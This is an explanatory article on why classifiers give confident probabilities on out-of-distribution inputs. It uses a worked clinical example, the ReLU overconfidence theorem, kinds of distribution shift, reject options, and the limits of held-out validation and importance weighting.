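# Classifiers that abstain on out-of-distribution inputs: why confident probabilities can mislead when test data differ from training data

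## What does a classifier's probability say, and about which inputs?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Developers use a learning algorithm to fit a model to training data, which are examples whose classes they already know, rather than writing the rules by hand. Spam filters, programs that read handwritten postcodes, and programs that sort photographs of skin lesions by diagnosis all work this way. Most classifiers also give a probability for the class they pick. This probability can be high even when the input belongs to no class on the list, so a high probability does not always mean the answer is safe to act on.

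Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, report on a 2019 competition for skin cancer software. Entrants received 25,331 training images of eight skin diseases. The 8,238 test images included those eight and other diagnoses that were not in the training images. Entrants knew this in advance and could put such images in a ninth category. The algorithms beat a panel of 18 dermatologists on most of the eight diseases. On the diagnoses outside the training data, the dermatologists were right 26% of the time and the algorithms 6%. The 25 best algorithms classified 47.1% of those images as malignant, which would have led to many unnecessary biopsies in a clinic.

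Those algorithms are seven years old, but the problem persists. Hospitals now use classifiers that identify tumours from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that differs between tumour types. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn that these classifiers can, in rare instances, give a high-confidence prediction for a tumour whose type is missing from the training data. They collected 33 clinical samples from outside the training data that a classifier in clinical use had misclassified.

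### From an input to a probability

An invented example shows where a classifier's probability comes from. A clinic has records of equal numbers of patients with disease 1 and disease 2. In each record, the input, x, is the level of a blood marker and the body temperature, and the label, y, is the disease. The marker averages 10 in disease 1 and 14 in disease 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Temperature averages 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C in both diseases, so it does not help to tell them apart. Within each disease, the two measurements are normally distributed and independent of each other.

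Logistic regression is the simplest standard model for this job. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$P(y=2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=w\cdot x+b$$

The sum s is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, log-odds of 2 to 88%, and log-odds of 4 to 98%. With enough patients, the fitted model for this clinic is close to s = 4 × (marker − 12). The weight on temperature is close to zero because temperature carried no information about which of the two diseases a patient had.

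For more than two classes, the model computes one score ℓ for each class and converts the scores with a function named softmax:

$$P(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j}e^{\ell_j}}$$

Dietterich's *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* gives the same formula for the last step of a deep neural network. With two classes, it reduces to logistic regression. The formula turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and it gives the same probabilities for scores of −8, −9 and −10. Only the differences between scores matter, so the probabilities don't change when the support for every class drops by the same amount.

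The resulting number is the posterior probability, which is the model's estimate of the chance that input x has label k, given that one of the known labels is right. The model's confidence in its prediction for an input is the largest posterior probability it gives to any label for that input.

How far to trust a model's confidence depends on its calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a program that looks for retinal disease in eye scans. If the program is calibrated, about eight of every ten scans that it gives an 80% chance of disease show a diseased retina. A doctor can use these probabilities because a patient with a 30% chance of disease needs different follow-up from one with a 0.1% chance, even though the program would classify both as probably healthy. To measure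 calibration, researchers usually sort predictions into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size, to get the expected calibration error (ECE).

Dietterich points out that if 70% of cases belong to class 1, a program that ignores its input and always predicts class 1 with 70% probability is perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration is also an average over some population of inputs, and Rudner and Toner note that nothing guarantees a calibrated model will stay calibrated when that population changes.

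### What the probability takes for granted

Bayes' rule makes the assumptions visible. Write π_k for the share of class k among the inputs, and f_k(x) for the density of class k at x, which measures how common inputs like x are among members of that class. The correct posterior probability is then

$$P(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\pi_k f_k(x)}{\sum_{j}\pi_j f_j(x)}$$

The denominator sums over only the known classes, so the first assumption is that one of the known labels is right.

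Suppose a patient arrives at the clinic with a marker level of 13 and a temperature of 37 °C. The log-odds are 4, and the model gives disease 2 a probability of 98%. The next patient also has a marker level of 13, but a temperature of 41 °C. That is eight standard deviations above anything typical of either disease, and the bell curve makes both f₁(x) and f₂(x) smaller by a factor of about 80 trillion. The factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The model gives disease 2 a probability of 98% again. (Real temperatures stray from the average more often than a bell curve allows, so the real factor would be smaller. It would cancel all the same, provided it was equal for both diseases.)

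The fit is sound, and 98% is the right answer given that the patient has disease 1 or disease 2. But suppose that one patient in a million has a third disease, which usually causes a fever of 41 °C. Bayes' rule would then need a third term in the denominator, and for the feverish patient that term would be much larger than the other two. The model lacks this term because nobody in the training data had the third disease. Rudner and Toner make the same point with a postcode reader scanning a page with a bug splattered across it. The program must assign the ten digits scores that add up to one, and it has no "none of the above" option. Adding that option is hard because developers rarely have examples that represent everything it would need to cover. Entrants in the skin competition had such an option as a ninth category, but the median entry correctly classified only 1% of the images that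 belonged there.

The second assumption is that the input resembles the training inputs. The clinic's model ignores temperature because temperature made no difference among patients between roughly 35.5 and 38.5 °C. Disease 1 may also raise the marker level in patients with a high fever. The training data contain no evidence either way, but the formula still returns 98%. So even when one of the known labels is right, the posterior probability for an input unlike the training data is an extrapolation, and a reader can't tell this from the probability alone.

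### How the test data can differ

Statisticians treat training inputs as draws from a probability distribution, here called P, and the inputs a model receives in use as draws from a distribution Q. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a distribution other than P. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) observe in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that developers train most models under the closed-world assumption that P and Q are the same. The three ways this assumption can fail that matter most here affect a posterior probability differently.

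Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency or kind while the rule that labels them stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of an image classifier used at night. The objects are familiar, but the classifier is likely to perform worse. Every input still has a correct label on the list, so the first assumption holds, but the second is doubtful.

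Label shift means that the known classes change in frequency while each class looks the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model trained in August to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, using data in which 0.1% of patients have it. By January the model is flagging 5% of patients. X-rays of people with pneumonia look the same as before, and no single image is unusual. The model's posterior probabilities are still wrong, because they use August's class shares π_k in Bayes' rule. If the true rate in January is 5%, an X-ray that received a 2% probability of pneumonia in August should now receive about 52%. Lipton and colleagues show how to correct this by estimating the new shares from the model's predictions on unlabelled test data. Their method requires, among other conditions, that every class in the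 test data also appears in the training data.

The third disease breaks that condition because it is a new class, so no training label is correct for it. The 2024 paper's example is a bicycle shown to a model with no bicycle category. Researchers often call this "semantic shift". Yang and colleagues also call it "label shift", which could lead readers to confuse it with the pneumonia case. Reweighting the known classes doesn't help, because every answer the model can give is wrong.

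Real deployments often mix these three kinds of shift. A fourth kind, concept shift, occurs when the labels change meaning, as when doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats". The inputs would look exactly as before, so no method that examines only the inputs could detect the change.

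### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

A clinician might hesitate over a patient who falls between two known diseases, or over one who resembles neither. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) build their survey of the field, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, on this distinction. Ambiguity, as they define it, can arise where classes overlap, and more training data will not remove it. At a marker level of exactly 12, for instance, disease 1 and disease 2 are equally likely however many records the clinic collects. An unfamiliar input is very different from anything in the training data. It may come from a situation nobody sampled, a broken sensor, or someone trying to deceive the model. More training data would help with such inputs, but only if someone knew which data to collect.

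A posterior probability measures only the first kind of doubt. It compares the known classes with each other, so it falls towards 50% when two of them fit about equally well, and it stays high when one fits badly and the other fits much worse. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), which presents a method for finding inputs that a neural network is likely to misclassify, addresses this gap by adding a second score to its ambiguity score. The ambiguity score does not detect inputs, such as the patient with the fever, that fit one class better than its rivals but lie where that class has few examples.

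The simplest way for a classifier to handle an uncertain case is to abstain, which means returning no prediction and usually leaving the case to a person. A more informative option is to return a prediction set, which contains all the labels the classifier identifies as possible. With two classes, there are four such sets: {1}, {2}, {1, 2} and the empty set, which amounts to an abstention. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. The designer chooses a permitted miss rate, α, and aims for coverage of at least 1 − α.

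In the clinic, one could set α to 5% and check, for each disease separately, whether the patient falls within the range of the most typical 95% of patients with that disease. For these bell curves, that means lying within about 2.45 standard deviations of the disease's average, counting both measurements together. Four patients illustrate the four possible answers.

| Marker | Temperature | Posterior probability of disease 2 | Prediction set |
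|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 37 °C | 2% | {1} |
| 13 | 37 °C | 98% | {2} |
| 12 | 37 °C | 50% | {1, 2} |
| 13 | 41 °C | 98% | empty |

The second and fourth patients have the same posterior probability but different sets. The sets differ because the fit to each disease is assessed separately, so a poor fit to both does not cancel out as it does in the posterior probability.

Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, considered test data that contain the known classes in new proportions, plus a share ε of outliers that belong to none of the training classes. They warned that posterior probabilities may not reveal this mismatch, and illustrated it with a logistic regression that gives confident predictions for points far from its training data. They proposed a method that returns the empty set for such inputs.

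An empty set suggests, but does not prove, that an input is unfamiliar. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats a two-label set as a rejection for ambiguity and an empty set as a rejection for novelty. But it counts an empty set as an error when the patient has one of the known diseases, because the set omits the true label. At α = 5%, up to one in twenty of the clinic's ordinary patients would get an empty set because they are unusual examples of a disease in the training data. A smaller α gives fewer of them empty sets, but it also widens the region around each known disease, so some patients with the third disease will then fall inside.

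## Why does confidence grow with distance from the training data?

The clinic's model gave the feverish patient the same 98% probability as a patient at 37 °C, because temperature has no weight in its formula. For most unusual inputs the result is worse, because the probability rises towards 100% as the input moves away from the training data. This happens because the log-odds are a linear function of the input, s = w·x + b.

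### Log-odds along a ray

Start at the origin and move in some direction u, so that after a distance t the input is x = tu. The log-odds are then

$$s(tu)=t\,(w\cdot u)+b$$

If w·u is positive, s grows without limit as the input moves farther in direction u, and the probability of class 2 tends to 1. If w·u is negative, s falls without limit and the probability of class 1 tends to 1. The score s stays at b only when w·u is zero, which means that u is parallel to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where s = 0 and both classes get 50%. In two dimensions, only two directions are parallel to the boundary. Starting from a point other than the origin changes only the constant term.

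In the clinic, each extra unit of the blood marker adds 4 to the log-odds of disease 2, which multiplies the odds by about 55. At a marker level of 20, six standard deviations above the average for disease 2, the model gives disease 2 a probability within about 10⁻¹⁴ of 1. A patient with a marker level of 12 gets a 50% probability of disease 2 at both 37 °C and 41 °C, because the decision boundary is parallel to the temperature axis.

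That exception is fragile because, with a finite number of patients, the fitted weight on temperature will be close to zero but not exactly zero. If the weight is 0.2 per degree and a nurse types 370 instead of 37.0, the typo adds 66.6 to the log-odds of disease 2. For a patient whose marker level fits both diseases equally well, the model then predicts disease 2 with an estimated chance of error of about 10⁻²⁹.

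Confidence depends on the distance from the decision boundary, which equals the size of s divided by the length of w. It tends to grow with distance from the training data because moving away from the data in most directions also means moving away from the boundary. A two-class model is less than 95% confident only where s is between −2.94 and 2.94. For the clinic, that range corresponds to marker levels from 11.26 to 12.74. Confidence is above 95% at all marker levels outside that range, however low or high.

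Within that region, the confidence score soon stops being informative. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that once confidence is high, inputs at distances d and 10d from the boundary get indistinguishable scores. At a marker level of 15, an ordinary reading for disease 2, the model's confidence is 99.9994%. At a level of 42, which is ten times as far from the boundary and far above any patient's level in the records, a computer would print 100%.

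Confidence rises faster when w is longer, and training can make w very long. If a straight line separates the two classes perfectly in the training data, doubling w and b keeps every training prediction correct and makes each one more confident. This improves the fit, so the weights keep growing until the developer stops the training or a penalty on large weights limits them. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) offers this as a simple explanation for inflated probabilities in deep neural networks, whose last layer is usually a logistic regression.

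### What the fit leaves out

A learning algorithm for logistic regression picks the w and b that make the training labels most probable, given the training inputs. Carnegie Mellon University's *Linear Classification*, a set of lecture notes, writes the probability of the whole data set as a product of two parts:

$$\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i)\;\times\;\prod_i p(x_i)$$

Here p(x) is the density of the inputs across all classes. The weights appear only in the part on the left, so the part on the right does not affect the fit. As Loog (2017) states in *Supervised Classification*, the best w and b are therefore the same whatever model one chooses for p(x).

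The weights are fitted to labeled training inputs, but the finished formula doesn't contain information about where those inputs lay. If another clinic's patients had temperatures from 35 to 42 °C, and temperature was just as useless there for telling the two diseases apart, training would produce practically the same formula. The two models would then return practically the same probability for a patient with a temperature of 41 °C, even though that reading would be routine at the second clinic and unheard of at the original one.

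The Carnegie Mellon University notes list making no assumption about the density of the inputs as an advantage, because such an assumption could be wrong. Loog gives the same reason for modelling P(y | x) directly. He also notes that one can derive P(y | x) from a full model of inputs and labels, but can't derive the full model from P(y | x). Someone who has only P(y | x) therefore cannot work out how unusual an input is.

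Confidence can also grow with distance when a classifier models the inputs. Linear discriminant analysis, an older method, models each class as a bell curve, with the same spread and orientation for every class. *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) shows that the resulting log-odds are linear in x, exactly as in logistic regression. So even a statistician who knew the density of every class would report the same growing confidence if they reported only the posterior probability.

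### A worked example

Take a single measurement, x. In class 1 it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In class 2 the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is again 1. The classes are equally common, so the log-odds are the difference between the logarithms of the two densities:

$$s=-\frac{(x-3)^2}{2}+\frac{x^2}{2}=3x-4.5$$

The squares cancel. They are the terms that make each density collapse far from its own mean, and without them only the comparison between the classes remains. (If the two spreads differed, a square would survive. The log-odds would then eventually grow with the square of the distance, and the wider class would win on both sides.)

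At x = 3, the centre of class 2, the log-odds are 4.5 and the model gives class 2 a probability of 98.9%. At x = 10, the log-odds are 25.5 and the probability of class 2 is within about 8×10⁻¹² of 1. Yet the density of class 2 at x = 10 is only about 9×10⁻¹², and roughly one member of class 2 in 780 billion has a measurement of 10 or more. The probability of class 2 is still close to 1 because the density of class 1 there is far lower, at about 8×10⁻²³.

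We can now add a third class that makes up one input in a thousand, with the other two classes sharing the rest equally. The third class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20, so its members are spread thinly over a wide range.

| x | Density of class 2 | Probability that class 2 is wrong, with two classes | Probability of the third class, with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
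| 6 | 0.004 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 0.009 |
| 7 | 0.0001 | 7×10⁻⁸ | 0.22 |
| 8 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 3×10⁻⁹ | 0.96 |
| 10 | 9×10⁻¹² | 8×10⁻¹² | all but 3×10⁻⁷ |

The third class makes almost no difference for ordinary inputs. At x = 3, the classifier still gives class 2 a probability of 98.9%. At x = 10, it gives nearly all the probability to the third class and almost none to class 2.

As with the feverish patient, the two-class calculation was correct, but the assumption that one of the known labels is right was not. This assumption hardly matters at x = 3, where class 2 explains the measurement well, but at x = 10 neither known class explains it, so the classifier's confidence depends entirely on the assumption.

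This result depends little on the third class's exact share of inputs or its width, but it does depend on its location. If the class made up one input in a billion, it would still get 79% of the probability at x = 10. If it were a hundred times wider and kept its original share of one input in a thousand, it would get all but about 2×10⁻⁵. But a narrow third class centred at −10 would have essentially no members near x = 10, so class 2 would keep its near-certainty there. The training data contain no third class, so they can't show which of these cases applies. The modeller has to make an assumption, and using a two-class model means assuming that no other class exists.

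### The same failure in two dimensions

Guan and Tibshirani open their paper with a picture of this situation. The upper half shows a training set of two classes, plotted as black and blue points, and the curves along which a logistic regression gives one class a probability of 5% or 95%. The test data, in red, come from a very different distribution and lie well away from both classes. The model has an extremely low loss on held-out training data, yet it confidently assigns most of the red points to class 1.

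The lower half applies the rule that gave the clinic's feverish patient an empty set. Here, an ellipse surrounds the most typical 95% of each class. Most training points get the correct label, and the method abstains on the test points.

The picture is more persuasive about the problem with logistic regression than about the remedy. The ellipses are based on the true densities, which Guan and Tibshirani knew because they had generated the data themselves. Anyone with real data would have to estimate the densities, which is hard when each input consists of many numbers. The red points could also be members of class 1 that have shifted for some reason, in which case the confident label would be right. Guan and Tibshirani say only that they would "most likely" consider such points outliers, and that it is usually better to make no prediction so far from the training samples.

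### Neural networks built from straight pieces

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large family of neural networks behaves no better far from the training data, even though neural networks can draw curved and intricate boundaries. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple function to each result. In a ReLU network, that function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer produces the class scores that go into softmax.

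The proof begins with the zeros. For any given input, some of the network's units output zero and the rest pass their value on. As long as this pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so its scores have the form

$$\ell(x)=Vx+a$$

where V is a table of weights with one row per class and a is a list of constants. A different pattern brings a different V and a. The inputs that share a pattern fill a region with flat sides. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

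A ray from the origin through some input x cannot return to a convex region after leaving it, because the line segment between any two points in a convex region lies inside that region. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the score of class k at the point tx is t(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. Let m be the class for which v_k·x is largest. Its lead over any other class j is

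$$t\,(v_m-v_j)\cdot x+a_m-a_j$$

which grows in proportion to t. Softmax depends only on such leads. The probability of class m is 1 divided by 1 plus a sum of terms, one for each rival, and each term shrinks exponentially as m's lead over that rival grows. The probability therefore tends to 1. Far enough out, in other words, the network is a linear classifier, and the argument for logistic regression applies to it.

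The theorem needs one condition, that no region's V has two identical rows. If two rows were identical, those two classes' scores would differ by the same constant throughout the region, so the gap between them could not grow with distance. Hein and colleagues call it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition, unless its output were constant. Even when the condition is met, a ray can run in a direction where two classes tie exactly, just as a ray can run parallel to the boundary of a logistic regression. Such directions are vanishingly rare, which is why the theorem covers "almost any" input rather than every input.

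A toy network with one input and two units shows both the rule and the exception. Let the log-odds of class 2 be

$$s=3\max(0,x)-5\max(0,x-2)-1$$

Between 0 and 2, s equals 3x − 1, and above 2 it equals 9 − 2x. Suppose the training data run from 0 to 3. At x = 3 the network gives class 2 a probability of 95%. At x = 4.5 it gives each class 50%, and at x = 10 it gives class 1 a probability of 99.998%, although the nearest training data belong to class 2. So confidence need not rise steadily with distance from the training data, and the highest probability can go to an unexpected class. Below 0 both units output zero, so s stays at −1 and confidence stays at 73% however far x is from the data. This is the exceptional case of identical rows, which arises easily in a network with two units but much less easily in one with many thousands.

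*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the result to inputs where a single feature grows and the others stay fixed, which is closer to the mistyped temperature. This needs somewhat stronger conditions, chiefly that the growing feature affects every class's score in the outermost region, and each by a different amount. The paper also shows that when a system averages several networks, other measures of uncertainty, such as how much the networks' predictions differ, approach a fixed value as the feature grows. That value need not indicate high confidence, since networks that become certain of different classes average out to something in between. But once an input is far enough out, moving it a thousand times further barely changes its measured uncertainty. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether the results hold for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models.

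### Why rescaling the scores does not help

Temperature scaling is a standard fix for overconfident networks. A developer divides all the scores by a constant T before applying softmax. T is typically chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. When T is above 1, every prediction becomes less confident.

Because T is a constant and the leads between scores grow without limit, dividing by T only means that an input has to be further from the training data to reach the same confidence. In the two-class example, T = 2 raises the model's probability that class 2 is wrong at x = 10 from 8×10⁻¹² to 3×10⁻⁶, but by x = 18.5 it is back at 8×10⁻¹². With two classes, dividing by T also doesn't change the ranking of inputs by confidence.

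Hein and colleagues conclude that the flaw lies in the architecture and that adjusting the outputs cannot remove it. In the same paper, however, they prove that networks built from radial basis functions, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored example, give almost equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to a neural network that becomes more probable than the original classes as the input moves away from the data, much like the broad third class in the worked example.

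### Images cannot go to infinity

The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, but a pixel's brightness has a minimum and a maximum, usually written as 0 and 1, so every image lies inside a box. The outermost region, where the theorem guarantees near-certainty, may lie entirely outside that box. Hein and colleagues say that their result does not apply directly to images.

They tested how far outside the box of valid pixel values an input must be before a network becomes almost certain. They fed random noise to networks trained on four standard image collections and multiplied the noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on small photographs of objects. Most of these inputs were no longer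 valid images. After the experimenters projected them back into the box, between 98.7% and 99.9% still got more than 95% confidence, so high confidence was not confined to impossible brightness values. The projected images were still odd. For example, with a factor of 8.1, cutting off the excess leaves about 88% of the pixel values at their maximum.

The same networks were less confident on images that had not been rescaled. The network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs from those classes, 80% on images of house numbers and 83% on smoothed noise. The last two figures are far too high for images that belong to none of the ten classes, but the ray argument alone gives no reason to expect any drop from 95%.

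In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue that this fall is the usual pattern when inputs consist of many numbers. They trained networks on eight collections of images and text and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar versions of the data, such as blurred photographs, sketches of the same objects, and reviews by other customers. They measured unfamiliarity by how well a simple model could be trained to tell the new data from the training data. As the data became less familiar, the predictions moved closer to the best constant guess, the one a network would make if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so it is usually unconfident.

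This finding is compatible with the theorem, as the formula Vx + a shows. Multiplying an input by a large factor makes Vx outweigh the constants in a. In the networks Kang and colleagues studied, unfamiliar inputs instead produced smaller signals in the later layers than familiar ones did, because they matched the patterns in the weights less well. The constants then dominated the output, and they had come to encode something close to the average label.

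When inputs have many dimensions, movement should often be nearly parallel to the boundary, though rarely exactly so. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images, which consist of 3,072 numbers each, a step in a random direction typically changes the log-odds by about a fiftieth as much as a step of the same length straight away from the boundary. Confidence still tends to 1 along nearly every ray, but an image may reach the edge of the box of allowed pixel values long before its confidence gets close to 1. The clinic's model lacks this protection because it has only two inputs.

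Kang and colleagues do not claim that this pattern is reliable, and they report exceptions. When they altered digits to mislead a network, its internal signals grew and its predictions moved further from the constant guess. In a network trained to estimate people's ages from photographs, blur moved the predictions towards the average, while speckled noise moved them away from it, towards older ages. They tentatively suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar image can produce a strong prediction when it contains a feature that was informative in training, even if that feature no longer indicates the same thing.

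## Why does testing on held-out data not reveal the problem?

Developers normally test a classifier before release using held-out validation. They shuffle the labelled data, keep back a random part, train on the rest, and count the mistakes on the part they kept back. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data by splitting it into several parts and keeping back each in turn. Both methods detect a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but neither would detect the clinic's problem with the feverish patient.

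### What a held-out score estimates

Write e(x) for the chance that the model's prediction is wrong on an input x. Held-out inputs come from the training distribution P, so the share of mistakes among them estimates

$$R_P=\int e(x)\,P(x)\,dx$$

For the clinic's model, R_P is about 2.3%, because about 2.3% of patients with each disease have a marker level on the wrong side of 12. With 1,000 held-out records, the measured error would usually be within one percentage point of R_P, and the model would also look well calibrated. Both results would be correct. Guan and Tibshirani note that sample splitting gives a relatively faithful picture when the test data have the same distribution as the training data. But the held-out records are a random sample of the clinic's records, so, like the training records, they contain no patient with a temperature of 41 °C.

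The error that matters in use is an average over the test distribution Q:

$$R_Q=\int e(x)\,Q(x)\,dx$$

The two averages can be far apart even when the model has seen examples of every kind of input. Suppose that one region of inputs holds 1% of the training distribution. The model is wrong on 40% of inputs there, because it had few examples to learn from, and on 1% of inputs elsewhere. Validation then shows an error of

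$$0.01\times 0.40+0.99\times 0.01\approx 1.4\%$$

If the region holds 60% of the test inputs, the test error is

$$0.60\times 0.40+0.40\times 0.01=24.4\%$$

Both calculations use the same model. More held-out data would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the 1.4% validation error more precise. If no test inputs fall in the region, the test error is 1%, slightly lower than the validation error.

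### Converting one average into the other

Multiplying and dividing by P(x) turns the test error into an average over the training distribution:

$$R_Q=\int e(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x)\,dx$$

The density ratio, Q(x)/P(x), measures how much more common an input is in use than in training. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) gives the same identity for any measure of loss. In the example, the ratio is 0.60/0.01 = 60 inside the region and 0.40/0.99 ≈ 0.4 outside it. Counting each held-out mistake in the region 60 times, and every other mistake 0.4 times, gives an error rate of 24.4% on average.

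The identity holds under two conditions. The chance of error at each x must be the same in use as in training, which is true under covariate shift. P(x) must also be above zero wherever Q(x) is, because otherwise the fraction divides by zero and the held-out data contain no points there to weight.

To see why the second condition matters, suppose the clinic sends everyone with a temperature above 39 °C straight to a hospital, so its records contain no such patient. The marker might average 10 in disease 1 and 14 in disease 2 at every temperature, or the two averages might be swapped above 39 °C. The clinic's records would look the same in either case, so no calculation on them could distinguish the two. Training would produce the same model, and validation would show the same 2.3% error. If the hospital then used the model on its patients above 39 °C, the error would be 2.3% in the first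 case and 97.7% in the second.

With a new class, the other condition fails as well. The model is wrong on every member of such a class, so if a share ε of the test inputs are outliers and the error on the known classes stays at R_P, the test error is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R_P+\varepsilon$$

At ε = 10%, the clinic's error would rise from 2.3% to about 12%, while the validation error would stay at 2.3%. Reweighting can't fix this, even when members of the new class look like ordinary patients. A patient with the third disease, a marker level of 13 and a normal temperature lies where P has plenty of mass, but the held-out patients nearby all had disease 1 or disease 2, so the model's accuracy on them does not apply to this patient. New kinds of attack on computer networks, which Guan and Tibshirani used to test their method, pose the same problem.

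### The price of reweighting

Where both conditions hold, a developer can use the identity directly. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed multiplying the error on each held-out point by the density ratio at that point before averaging. This works because, in the expected weighted error, the P(x) in the ratio's denominator cancels the probability density P(x) of drawing the point, leaving an average over Q. If the developer holds out one point at a time, the weighted average equals, in expectation, the test error of a model trained on one fewer point. This result holds for any model, learning algorithm and measure of error.

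The proof assumes that the density ratio is known and finite. Sugiyama and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean "weak" extrapolation, which is prediction where there are few training points rather than none.

One of their simulations shows how much the weights can matter. They fitted straight lines to a curve, using 150 training points centred at x = 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The test points were centred at x = 2, so half of them lay beyond 2, where there would be only about three or four training points. They used cross-validation to choose how strongly the fit favoured training points typical of the test data. Over 1,000 repetitions, the settings chosen by ordinary cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.356. Those chosen by the weighted version gave 0.077, close to the 0.069 that the best setting in each repetition would have given. The results were only slightly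 worse when they estimated the two densities from data, but this is much easier when each input is a single number than when it is an image.

The drawback is that a few points end up carrying most of the weight. Out of 1,000 held-out points in the example above, about ten fall in the region with 40% error, and the model gets about four of them wrong. Each of those mistakes adds six percentage points to the estimated test error, so one mistake more or fewer moves the estimate from 24% to 30% or 18%. Statisticians summarise this loss with the effective sample size,

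$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where w_i is the weight of point i. Here it comes to about 28, so by this measure the 1,000 held-out points are worth 28 points drawn from the test distribution. (That is slightly generous, because in this example the mistakes are concentrated among the heavily weighted points.) With only 100 held-out points, there is a 37% chance that none falls in the region at all. The weighted estimate would then be below 1%, with no sign that anything was missing.

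Developers also have to obtain the weights. Guan and Tibshirani modeled changes in the shares of the known classes partly because those shares are much easier to estimate than the density of the inputs.

### Satellite images under cloud

The 24.4% in the example comes from numbers chosen for illustration, but a large recent experiment measured how logistic regression performs when its inputs deteriorate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) took 16 image encoders, which are networks that convert an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one consisted of random filters. The researchers froze the encoders and trained a multi-class logistic regression, known in this setting as a linear probe, on their outputs for four collections of satellite and aerial scenes with between 10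 and 45 classes. They then tested each probe on clean images and on copies with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur, at five levels of severity.

On clean test images, the probes averaged 0.84 accuracy and were well calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.04, but their results on the degraded copies were very different.

| Degradation | Accuracy at level 3 | Accuracy at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
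| Cloud | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Sensor noise | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Part of this fall in accuracy is unavoidable, because at level 5 the cloud covers the whole image and a human analyst might not recognise the scene either. A well-calibrated model would be unsure about such images, but the ECE at that level ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the encoder, nearly all of it from overconfidence. Confidence can fall on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues found, but still fall much less than accuracy.

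Calibration on clean images did not help to predict which encoder would be best calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 encoders by calibration on clean images and again under cloud, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the clean order is no guide to the cloudy one. The correlation was 0.07 at severity level 3 and 0.04 at level 5. Accuracy rankings were somewhat more stable, with a correlation of 0.39 at level 3. With only 16 encoders, these figures are imprecise, but rankings became less stable as severity increased under all three kinds of degradation.

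Recalibrating on clean data did not help. The researchers fitted temperature scaling on 400 clean images, as a developer without access to cloudy ones would have to. For the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, the expected calibration error (ECE) under level 3 cloud went from 0.400 to 0.403. Averaging five separately trained probes helped a little at that level. A more elaborate probe based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the miscalibration under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

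Lehmann and colleagues also examined whether the probes could avoid mistakes by declining to answer when confidence was low. Dropping the least confident tenth of predictions raised accuracy on clean images, but this gain shrank to zero as the cloud thickened. They also compared a probe's error rate, averaged over all answer rates, with what it would be if every wrong prediction had lower confidence than every right one. The actual error rate was higher by 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 under level 3 cloud and 0.201 under level 5.

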